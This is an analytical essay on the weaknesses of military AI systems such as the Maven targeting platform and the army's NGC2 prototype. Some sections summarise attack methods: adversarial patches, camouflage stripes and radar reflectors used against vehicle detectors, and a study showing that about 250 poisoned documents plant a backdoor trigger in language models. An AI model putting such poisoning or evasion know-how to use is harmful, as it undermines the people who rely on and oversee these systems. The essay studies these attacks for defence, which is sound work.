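# How design and institutional choices make military AI systems vulnerable

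## What a military AI system is and what makes it vulnerable

A military AI system combines a trained model with sensors, software, records and people. The model may recognise a vehicle in a satellite image, rank a list of targets, steer a drone or forecast which spare parts a brigade will need. Armed forces have used such systems in Ukraine, in Gaza and in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

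The best documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's intelligence and targeting platform, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone video. Every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in one region or field) now uses it, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Most public evidence about the weaknesses of military AI is American, because the United States publishes audits and has a press that reports on its programmes. This evidence is a poor guide to whether other countries' systems are better or worse.

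### From sensor to strike

Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher pulls out of a shed. A drone, satellite or radar must first detect it. The command's intelligence directorate draws on these sensors and on intercepted communications. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed its copy of Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide by the Washington think tank CSIS.

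A computer-vision model, a program that recognises objects in images, then scans the video and puts a yellow box around the truck on an analyst's screen. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, has produced such models for Maven, and private firms have supplied others. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) counts at least 21 companies in the army exercises that shaped the platform and reports that the contractor ECS Federal added and removed suppliers.

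Palantir's software combines the detection with the command's other information about the location, including the positions of friendly units and official databases that record each known site's purpose. Intelligence staff also keep "no-strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Users can sort the resulting candidate targets by type, such as missile batteries or radar stations, and rank them by importance. Accounts differ on how much the language model inside Maven, Anthropic's Claude, contributes to this process. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Claude and Maven as one combined system that generates ranked target lists. *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (Defense One, 2026) describes Claude as an interface that helps the other modules work together and does not itself recommend targets.

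People review the recommendation at more than one point. An analyst accepts or rejects the label in the yellow box, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of a strike, and the commander decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026).

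An algorithm proposes aircraft or batteries that could hit the truck, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A specialist called a weaponeer matches the target with an available munition, and the operations staff issue the order. After the strike, the sensors scan the same spot again. The damage report goes back into the platform and can prompt a new target list, so a mistake in the report becomes an input to the next round of targeting.

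The commander answers for the strike, but not for the Maven platform. The imagery agency and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) shared responsibility for the platform from 2022 until a March 2026 memo gave all of it to the CDAO, which the Pentagon has since renamed the Super Intelligence Office, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports. The programme's director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, is responsible for helping the platform expand across the force, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The office that supervises Maven therefore also promotes it. A separate body, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or operational test office, is responsible for independent testing of weapons under realistic conditions.

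### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, which means it is software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets or actions to the people who formally decide. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that American submissions to the United Nations use much the same definition, and that critics object that it covers naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

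The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons is clearer on paper than in equipment. Some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and crash into it, can switch between a mode in which a person authorises the attack and one in which the software carries it out. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Palantir's representatives described to Rozouvan an arrangement close to this boundary, in which a person approves the target and the platform makes the connections from sensor to weapon. Such a system still counts as decision support, but a single approval now has to replace the checks that several people used to make in the course of their work.

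Software faults can still cause harm when a human makes the decision. Mitt Regan, a professor of jurisprudence, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) that diplomats have focused too narrowly on autonomous weapons. In Gaza, Israel used AI for decision support. Algorithms produced lists of people and buildings, and officers chose from them. The soundness of those lists depended on how people had trained the models and where they had set the thresholds.

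### Training, confidence scores and thresholds

To train a detector, engineers collect thousands of images that people have labelled "launcher" or "not launcher". An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Because nobody specifies what a launcher looks like, the model relies on whatever pattern separates the two sets of images, which may be unrelated to launchers.

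The model gives each new image a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The designers or users choose an alert threshold, and only detections that score above it appear on the screen. Suppose a drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags 90 launchers and 5 per cent of the 9,900 other vehicles, which makes 495 false alerts. About 15 per cent of the 585 alerts are correct. At a threshold of 0.9, it flags 70 launchers and 1 per cent of the other vehicles. About 41 per cent of the 169 alerts are then correct, but the model misses 30 launchers instead of 10. Which threshold is better depends on how many analysts are free to check alerts and on how a commander weighs a missed launcher against an attack on a delivery truck.

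A confidence score of 0.9 means a nine-in-ten chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes and new images resemble the ones in that check. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. This gap between training data and conditions of use is called distribution shift, and the model's confidence scores may still be high when it occurs. A careful buyer therefore asks for a system's operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, sensors, targets and tasks for which someone has shown that it works. In the exercises that Probasco studied, soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm perform worse, and they worked with its developers to improve it. A unit under fire may have neither the time to notice such a problem nor developers at hand to help fix it.

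### Vulnerabilities and their triggers

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that can lead to harm when something triggers it. The trigger can be an enemy's action, an accident or ordinary use. A latent weakness is a vulnerability that an earlier decision created and that no one notices until it is triggered.

If every enemy launcher in the launcher detector's training images happened to be sand-coloured and every friendly truck green, the model would in effect learn to detect sand-coloured paint. It would do well in testing because the test images came from the same collection. But it would mistake friendly trucks for launchers if a dust storm coated them or a workshop repainted them for a desert posting. An enemy that worked out the rule could hide its launchers from the detector by painting them green.

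The dust and the workshop are safety problems because no attacker causes the harm, whereas the enemy's green paint is a security problem. The model's flaw is the same in all three cases, and the most direct repair is to retrain it on both sides' trucks in many colours, then test it on images from somewhere else. Better protection against hackers would have achieved nothing, since the enemy can paint a truck without access to the network.

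Security still differs from safety because an enemy, unlike a dust storm, can wait for the decisive day of a campaign. An attacker who finds a flaw can also use it repeatedly until someone fixes it. The failure rate that a force measures in ordinary use may therefore reveal a weakness but badly understate how much harm a competent opponent could do by exploiting it.

Regan recounts an older case in which the weakness was a display. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's equipment correctly showed the aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was changing, so the crew had to compare readings in their heads during a firefight. Key crew members reported that the airliner was descending when it was actually climbing. A systems engineer had earlier proposed displaying the rate of change, but the designers had not adopted the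 idea. Official investigators blamed human error under stress, but later researchers found that the design had made the error more likely. The evidence does not establish that the design caused the error, because the crew also misreported the aircraft's civilian identification signal, which the equipment had read correctly.

### Two theories of where weakness comes from

Jacquelyn Schneider (2016), in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, argues that dependence on digital technology makes a force both more effective and more vulnerable, which she calls the capability/vulnerability paradox. Her example is a fire-control radar for the Soviet-designed SA-3 anti-aircraft missile. Upgrading the radar from analogue to digital raised the advertised chance of a kill from 0.5 to between 0.72 and 0.99, but it also added a network, software and outsourced hardware that attackers could target. The digital version's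 operators also needed less training, so they could lose the skill to notice a deception and override it by hand.

The most important factor in her account is whether a force keeps a fallback. A digitally enabled force passes targets to the radar over a data link but can still use the radar's own targeting if the link fails, while a digitally dependent force has not kept that option. The same question applies to Maven. Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using the platform matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the platform goes down, the staff needed to do the work without it will not be available.

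Schneider's larger worry is that war becomes more likely, because the weaker side has reason to strike the networks first and the stronger side has reason to strike before that happens. Her later article, *The capability/vulnerability paradox and military revolutions*, identifies centralisation and dependence on data as the developments that could increase this risk. She and a co-author have also extended the argument to poisoned data sources and attacks on algorithms. In *The Information Technology Counter-Revolution*, Schneider and Macdonald (2021) recommend networks that can split into smaller working parts, weapons that lose effectiveness gradually, and paper procedures as a backup. They accept that these denser networks cost more and can be less efficient.

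In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay draws on economics to divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning automates prediction, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information, such as what an object in a photograph is. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but deciding whether to carry an umbrella also takes judgement about how much you mind getting wet. As prediction becomes easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable. Institutions have to supply both by agreeing on data standards, keeping databases accurate, granting access and settling disputes over the organisation's goals.

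Commercial firms can often meet these conditions. Lindsay argues that war tends to undermine them because it is rare, opponents deceive, and an army's own branches disagree about aims. He repeats a warning from the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile-defence project. Parnas wrote that fire-control software has to contain assumptions about enemy weapons, and that the enemy can change some of those weapons' characteristics "on the day of battle". Lindsay expects automation to do best in bureaucratic military work, such as logistics and administration, and advises armed forces to prepare for disappointment elsewhere.

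His theory leaves room for automating targeting, which is heavily bureaucratic and relies on databases, standard forms and chains of approval. The Iran campaign therefore doesn't necessarily contradict it. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a White House count reported by Klare, with Maven helping to pick out the priorities. That count measures output rather than the quality of the records behind it. One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab that American records apparently still treated as part of a military base.

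The two theories focus on different failures. Everyone notices when an enemy cuts a link that a force depends on, because the force slows or stops, but a wrong record is easier to miss because the force continues at full speed.

### Choices and enemies

Both theories are compatible with the claim to be tested, which is that many weaknesses in military AI come from choices about design, buying, staffing and upkeep, and that different choices can remove or reduce them. A case supports the claim if the weakness existed before any enemy acted, if someone knew of it or could have found it, and if an affordable alternative was available. Schneider gives civilian examples of the first condition in which no attacker was involved. On 8 July 2015, a faulty router grounded 1,200 United Airlines flights, and a software configuration problem stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange for four hours.

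A rival view emphasises capable enemies. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* stresses adversaries who exploit algorithms, steal or corrupt data and manipulate models. On this view, a careful designer can remove the easy openings, but a well-funded opponent will find the rest. Earlier assessments lend it some support. The operational test office concluded in its report for 2014 that determined attackers could probably gain a foothold in most Pentagon networks. Schneider herself, writing in 2016, judged that the technology of the day could not combine high capability with low vulnerability. If she was right, some choices only replace one vulnerability with another, and a buyer who wants less risk has to accept a less capable force.

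The public record probably over-represents failures without an attacker. Reporters and sometimes auditors learn of strikes that kill civilians, while both sides would probably keep a successful intrusion into a targeting model secret. Counting published cases therefore cannot show which kind of failure is more common. The cases are more useful for judging whether the people responsible for a particular weakness could have decided otherwise, and what they would have had to give up.

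## Training data, sensors and the choice of model

The first decision in building a recognition model is which images to train it on. In 2022 a labeller named Jordan Wright outlined hundreds of aircraft a day in satellite photographs so that a US intelligence agency could train an algorithm to find Russian weapons. The Japan Times (2022) describes him picking out a Tupolev Tu-160 bomber among overexposed, blurred shapes. Instead of the bomber itself, a model trained on his outlines might learn to recognise the colour of the concrete or the shadow an aircraft casts at the hour when the satellite passes. The hypothetical launcher detector learned sand-coloured paint in the same way. Training won't correct this as long as every bomber in the collection stands on concrete and nothing else does.

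In autumn 2023 Russian crews began laying tyres on the wings of Tu-160 and Tu-95 bombers at the Engels-2 air base, which Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, later used tyres on wings as her standard example of a model's limits. A human analyst would still recognise such an aircraft as a plane, but Moore said many computer-vision models have difficulty doing so, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*.

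### What the published accuracy figures measure

A test of an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program is a well-known example of distribution shift. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described it in December 2021. The program did well when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in slanting views from one sensor. When it had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

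Simpson's figure of 90 per cent was the confidence that the program assigned to its own answers, most of which were wrong. He gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions, so the common retelling of a fall from 90 per cent accuracy to 25 is mistaken. Military Times, repeating the story in 2026, said the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a test. The testers also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so nobody can tell from the published account which change made the program fail.

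Simpson found the model's false confidence more worrying than its low accuracy. An analyst can work around a model that is often wrong but reports low confidence, because the confidence scores show which answers to check. He put the blame on the people who chose the training data, not on the algorithm. The weakness existed before any enemy acted, and a test with a second sensor was enough to find it.

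It is harder to say whether better training data was available. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator cited by Defense One, traces this brittleness to collections with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. A company building a driverless car can fill such gaps by sending out more cameras, but the Pentagon cannot photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle whenever it likes.

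In 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's algorithms managed about 60 per cent, and only about 30 per cent in snow. Bloomberg's reporter, Katrina Manson, told Tech Policy Press that she had seen an unclassified demonstration of the platform at the army's 18th Airborne Corps, so other versions may have done better or worse. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a higher figure, about 80 per cent, for the project's first algorithm, a week into combat trials in the Middle East in December 2017. But that algorithm was sorting people, vehicles and buildings in video from one type of drone, while the later test involved finding tanks in several kinds of imagery, so the two figures don't show that Maven got worse.

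No newer accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. The Wire China, introducing an interview with Manson, notes that the platform has since moved from the deserts where it started to the South China Sea. That is a large distribution shift. Jon Bateman, who interviewed her for the Carnegie Endowment in 2026, complained that the government will not tell the public whether or how the main military AI systems work. The 2024 figures therefore show that snow was a serious problem for one generation of models, but not whether it still is.

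### Why rare targets make most alerts wrong

Even a current figure such as "correctly identifies a tank 60 per cent of the time" covers only cases where a tank is present. A commander also needs to know how often the model misidentifies a tractor as a tank. When targets are rare, that error rate matters more than the detection rate.

The launcher detector from the previous section, which had to find 100 launchers among 10,000 objects, shows why. At its lower threshold, about 15 per cent of its alerts were right. Suppose that snow or a new sensor causes it to find 60 per cent of the launchers instead of 90 and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the other objects instead of 5. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of each change separately.

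| Launchers found | Other objects wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 60% | 5% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 90% | 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 60% | 10% | 60 | 990 | 6% |

If the system misses a third of the launchers it used to find, the share of its alerts that are correct falls from 15 to 11 per cent. Doubling the rate of false alerts lowers that share further, because the false-alert rate applies to the 9,900 objects that are not launchers, while the detection rate applies only to the 100 launchers.

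A figure for "accuracy" does not show any of this. If accuracy means the share of all 10,000 objects sorted correctly, the model in the bottom row scores almost 90 per cent, because it correctly ignores 8,910 objects that are not launchers. A program that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent. A buyer given only this percentage should ask for the share of targets found, the share of other objects wrongly flagged, and how common the targets were in the test.

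Test collections usually contain a far higher share of targets than a real landscape does, because collecting images of empty fields seems a waste of effort. Suppose a model is tested on a collection in which 1,000 of the 10,000 objects are launchers, and two-thirds of its alerts are right. In a province where only 10 in 10,000 objects are launchers, fewer than 2 per cent of its alerts would be right, even if neither the model nor the look of the launchers had changed. The mix of objects is also part of the conditions of use, and a change in it can make a system's alerts unreliable even if the system passed every test of image recognition.

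### Adversarial inputs and how they transfer

An enemy can deliberately alter an image, sound or other signal so that a model gets it wrong. The altered signal is called an adversarial input. The attacker usually calculates which changes would most increase the model's error, then makes them. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle whose patterned shell led an image-recognition program to classify it as a rifle. Other researchers made a Tesla's driving software steer towards the oncoming lane by putting stickers on the road, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article from The Economist.

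An enemy would rarely have a copy of the model it wants to fool, but it can build a stand-in and use that to calculate adversarial inputs. These inputs often transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model also fools another, because models that learn the same task from similar images tend to pick up similar patterns.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker has to use a stand-in for the target model. They trained a simple model to sort small pictures into ten classes, such as trucks, ships and dogs, and it got 73 per cent right. When the attackers had a perfect copy of the model, its accuracy on altered pictures fell to 8 per cent. When they knew neither its design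 nor its training data and had to build a stand-in from their own pictures, it fell to 18 per cent. In three cases where they had partial knowledge, it fell to between 10 and 16 per cent. Random guessing would get 10 per cent right, so the model was close to useless in every case.

These results matter for the choice between a public base model and a private one. If a force adapts a freely available model, an enemy already has most of what it needs to build a stand-in. RAND advises the Pentagon to keep its training data and its models' internal numbers secret, but in this experiment complete secrecy lowered the attack's success rate by only ten percentage points. Secrecy may help more outside the laboratory. The attackers' pictures came from the same standard collection as the defenders', which made the stand-in unusually good, and blurring those pictures weakened the attack slightly. An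 enemy planning to hide its launchers from an American satellite would need overhead images resembling the satellite's. It could easily photograph its own launchers, though, while American trainers have difficulty getting pictures of them.

### From the laboratory to the field

An attacker in RAND's picture-sorting experiment could change every pixel, but in war an enemy without access to the network has to change the object itself, with paint or printed panels, and hope that the pattern still works as distance, light and camera angle vary. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a Jeep in an area of high desert and dense foliage. They designed colourful patches to defeat three vehicle-detection models, assuming complete knowledge of each, and filmed the Jeep with a drone from up to 400 feet.

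When the researchers added the patches digitally to the models' own image collections, detection fell to nearly zero. Printed patches were much less effective. They disrupted detection at around 100 feet, but stopped working above that height because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against long-range surveillance, which is too large for anything that moves. One of the three models, trained on satellite images, often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch, so ordinary distribution shift caused the kind of error the patches were meant to cause.

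Audio tests showed the same pattern. A speaker-recognition program identified voices in Mandarin recordings 82 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70 per cent under a sophisticated adversarial attack, 56 per cent with added static and 32 per cent with a reduced sampling rate, which makes the recording slightly coarser. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers borrowed the adversarial attack from work on transcription rather than designing it for speaker recognition. It still supports their main conclusion that an enemy who wants to hide usually has simpler and more reliable methods than adversarial attacks.

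This corrected earlier alarm. In 2019 the Belfer Center at Harvard had named the military as one of five areas that attacks on AI would affect most immediately. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees with RAND, warning that attacks from academic papers may fail in real situations. Its support is not fully independent, because it cites a 2022 work by Zhang and others that appears to be the RAND study. It adds that hacking the AI part of a system is often more practical than fooling it, if the attacker has network access. The near-zero detection rates with digital patches also support this. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against probably most adversarial attacks.

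RAND's reassuring finding has limits, some of which its researchers state. They studied only attempts to hide, not decoys. Decoys work by causing false alerts, which the base-rate calculation shows to be a detector's greatest weakness. If the enemy in the invented example sets out 500 decoys and the model flags 90 per cent of them, the share of alerts that are correct drops from 15 to about 9 per cent, and the analysts have 450 more pictures to check.

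The researchers also argue that a painted vehicle would be detected on video. Even if the paint worked in 99 per cent of frames, a camera taking 30 frames a second would detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. That holds only if missing the vehicle in one frame doesn't make missing it in the next more likely, which the researchers assume in a footnote. Successive frames show the same truck in the same paint from nearly the same angle, so misses probably come in long runs.

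The effect of printed patches also depends on distance. RAND considered surveillance aircraft at ranges of up to 250 kilometres, but an attack drone ends its flight a few metres from the target, well inside the range at which the patches worked.

### The striped trucks

Since RAND published, the war in Ukraine has provided something close to a field trial. In 2026 Russian military trucks began to appear in black and white stripes, which Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* compares with the "dazzle" paint of First World War ships. The stripes are probably a response to the Hornet, an American-made drone that costs about 4,600 dollars and hits Russian supply vehicles between 30 and 180 kilometres behind the front. Its makers trained it on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment, according to *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian report from Vesti.bg.

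Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, explains that the stripes make the truck unlike the images the Hornet's model was trained on. The painters have deliberately caused a distribution shift. They didn't need a copy of the model or, as far as anyone has reported, any calculation. RAND expected a sensible enemy to prefer cheap methods like this.

Nobody has published a test of whether the stripes work. Ukrainian analysts quoted in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* call them practically pointless, because naval dazzle paint was meant to confuse optical rangefinders on distant ships and recognition software works differently. That objection rebuts the comparison with ships but not Humphreys's argument, which depends on what the training images contain. The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express makes a stronger objection, repeated by Vesti.bg,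 that a human operator will recognise the truck anyway, and one using a thermal camera may not even notice the paint.

Humphreys expects the advantage to be temporary. Once developers have thousands of images of striped trucks, they can retrain the model, but the Russians can then change the pattern and restart the cycle. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, acknowledged to The Economist that the Russians were adapting but said that Ukraine was adapting faster. Zhang and colleagues drew a similar lesson from radar and its countermeasures in the Second World War, where the advantage went to whichever side noticed a failure and replaced the equipment sooner. They estimated that a fix would take days to weeks to develop and hours to install as a software update. Finding the problem could take any length of time, because a truck that the model misses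 produces no alert for anyone to investigate.

This cycle cannot be attributed entirely to the enemy or to the buyer's choices. No buyer in 2024 could have collected pictures of trucks that nobody had yet painted. But the buyer decided whether the drone would depend on one camera, and whether someone would keep looking for missed trucks and be able to retrain the model within days.

### One sensor or several

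A second kind of sensor makes a system harder to fool because a disguise usually works on only one kind. Paint changes what a camera records but has little effect on heat. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* reports that analysts think the painted stripes may leave thermal sensors largely unaffected.

Vehicles can be disguised from radar too. Zhang and colleagues simulated the effect of placing corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up on radar as bright spots, on vehicles. The reflectors cut a detection model's score, which reflects how well it finds vehicles and identifies their type, from 57 to 32 out of 100. After the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, its score on those images recovered to 56. An enemy who relied on reflectors would also draw attention to the location, because people and simple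 software notice bright spots on radar too.

Using several sensors helps only if the software combines their data well and the sensors don't fail together. RAND cites a civilian accident as a warning. In March 2018, an Uber test car with radar, a camera and a laser scanner killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed.

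A person wheeling a bicycle across the road at an unlikely spot was an unusual case for more than one part of the system. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason. This could happen in a targeting system whose camera and radar models both learned from images of the same few exercises. RAND recommends software that keeps a running record of each object and matches every new detection against it, regardless of the object's current label. Extra sensors also add expense and weight, which are easy to justify on a surveillance aircraft but may not be on a $4,600 drone that flies once.

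### Poisoned training data

Adversarial inputs attack a finished model, while data poisoning happens earlier, when an enemy plants examples in the training data so that the model learns something its makers did not intend. The most troublesome form is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

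*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Under that assumption, large models would be fairly safe, because even 0.1 per cent of their data is an enormous amount of text. For the study, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

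The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

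The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. They taught a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples they needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The finding gives armed forces less reason to feel safe using foundation models, the large general-purpose models, usually commercial, on which many applications are built. Their makers train them largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish 250 documents. But the finding is far from a demonstrated attack on a military system. Producing gibberish is a narrow and harmless behaviour, and nobody knows whether a more complicated one, such as misreporting a certain unit, would need many more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor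 planted in the first round of training survives the safety training that commercial models receive afterwards, though in one experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. All of their models processed language, so the figure of 250 cannot be reliably applied to a model that recognises vehicles.

Using a private, controlled collection of images stops attackers from poisoning the data through the web, but the people who handle the collection could still tamper with it. Souly and colleagues note that companies often gather fine-tuning data through outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though researchers have studied this risk less. A military image collection that contractors label by hand is vulnerable in the same way. The contract determines who owns that collection and whether the armed forces can inspect it.

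### What the remedies cost

Collecting a wider range of data is the most direct fix, and the radar experiment shows how well it can work against a known disguise, but someone has to know what to collect. For rare equipment, developers increasingly add synthetic images, which software generates from real ones. These can show a missile from new angles or in snow, but not a feature that nobody has photographed or thought of. They may also repeat the incidental features of the originals.

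A separate check can also catch unfamiliar images by comparing each new input with the training data and sending odd ones to a person. Simpson's test showed that the model's own confidence score is no substitute. In RAND's sound experiment, a simple statistical comparison clearly separated recordings with static, lower volume or a reduced sampling rate from the originals, but adversarial recordings were much harder to tell from clean ones. This suggests that such a check would probably catch striped trucks and new terrain more easily than a carefully calculated attack. The check also adds to analysts' workload, especially when a change such as the first snow of winter makes every image unfamiliar and sends them all for review at once.

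Robust training goes further by including altered images in the training, so that the model learns to classify them correctly. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, because the fine patterns that an attacker can manipulate often help the model classify unaltered images. Other defences have similar drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every picture before it reached the model, which made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent. They also tried splitting the training data among three models, so that two could be kept in reserve in case an enemy stole the first. Each model was weaker because it had less data, and under attack each scored 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data.

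Whether robust training is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy tries to deceive the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ordinary model finds 90 per cent of plain launchers and 20 per cent of disguised ones, while a robust model finds 80 and 60 per cent. If the enemy disguises fewer than one launcher in five, the ordinary model finds more launchers overall. Above that share, the robust model finds more. A force that bases its choice on peacetime observations, when disguise is rare, will choose the ordinary model, and the enemy can then disguise all its launchers in war.

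No known defence fully protects a model from attack. The law firm Baker Botts, summarising a 2024 taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes the existing defences as "incomplete at best". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that effort should instead go into designing the organisation and the wider system so that a fooled model does limited harm.

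A commander can forbid the use of a model in snow, or in any region or with any sensor for which it has not been tested. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes an Air Force official, Cropsey, who favours narrow uses because operators still have a fair intuition of what the results should look like and can second-guess the machine. Such a rule is easy to write, but following it requires analysts who can do the work without the model. An enemy who learns that the model is not used in snow will also prefer to move when it snows.

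Human confirmation is currently the most important limit in Ukraine. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. Stripes are unlikely to fool a human operator. Ukraine aims to build 10 million drones in 2026, and Infobae expects software to take over more of the operators' work as the number of drones grows.

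## Connections, permissions and language models inside military platforms

Retraining a launcher detector doesn't fix flaws in the software around it. Even if the model correctly labels a truck as a launcher, the next program in the chain can swap two digits of its coordinates, or someone with a stolen account can edit the record. The commander then sees the launcher at the wrong location, with the model's high confidence score still attached.

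Every data feed, application, user account and software tool on a platform gives an intruder another possible way in. Suppose a platform hosts 40 applications and an intruder has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into each one in a given year. If those chances are independent, the probability of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. The harm from a break-in depends on the application's permissions. An intruder sees only a fraction of the data if each application can read only the records it needs, but can see all of it if every application can read everything.

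The Pentagon knew of this danger long before it bought AI platforms. In 2015, according to Fortune (2016), its operational test office warned that remaining security flaws in an earlier army network, WIN-T Increment 2, put the wider defence network at risk because so many systems were interconnected.

### The NGC2 memo

Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is the army's replacement for the software it uses to manage artillery fire, logistics and airspace. Anduril, a maker of drones and battlefield software, won a $100 million contract in July 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division tested it, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that the system has four layers. From the bottom up, they are the radios, an infrastructure layer that combines the separate data feeds, the data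 layer and the applications.

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo about its security. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or task. The prototype kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside firms' applications that the army had never assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities still to be assessed, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA.

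These weaknesses compound one another. A stolen account or a flaw in a minor application could have given an attacker access to the whole platform, and without logs the intrusion would probably have gone unnoticed. Chiulli therefore judged that an enemy might gain "persistent undetectable access" and that the army should treat the system as "very high risk". However, the memo describes no actual intrusion, and the 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment may not all be exploitable, because code scanners flag many weaknesses that an attacker could never reach.

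In the memo, Chiulli also suggested a cause, "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", which Pomerleau quotes in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Anduril was open about preferring speed. The head of its mission command office said in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), "We're not waiting to create some sort of perfect system".

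Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the company had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform. That may be true, but the findings on access and logging concerned the combined system, which can be unsafe even if one supplier's part is sound.

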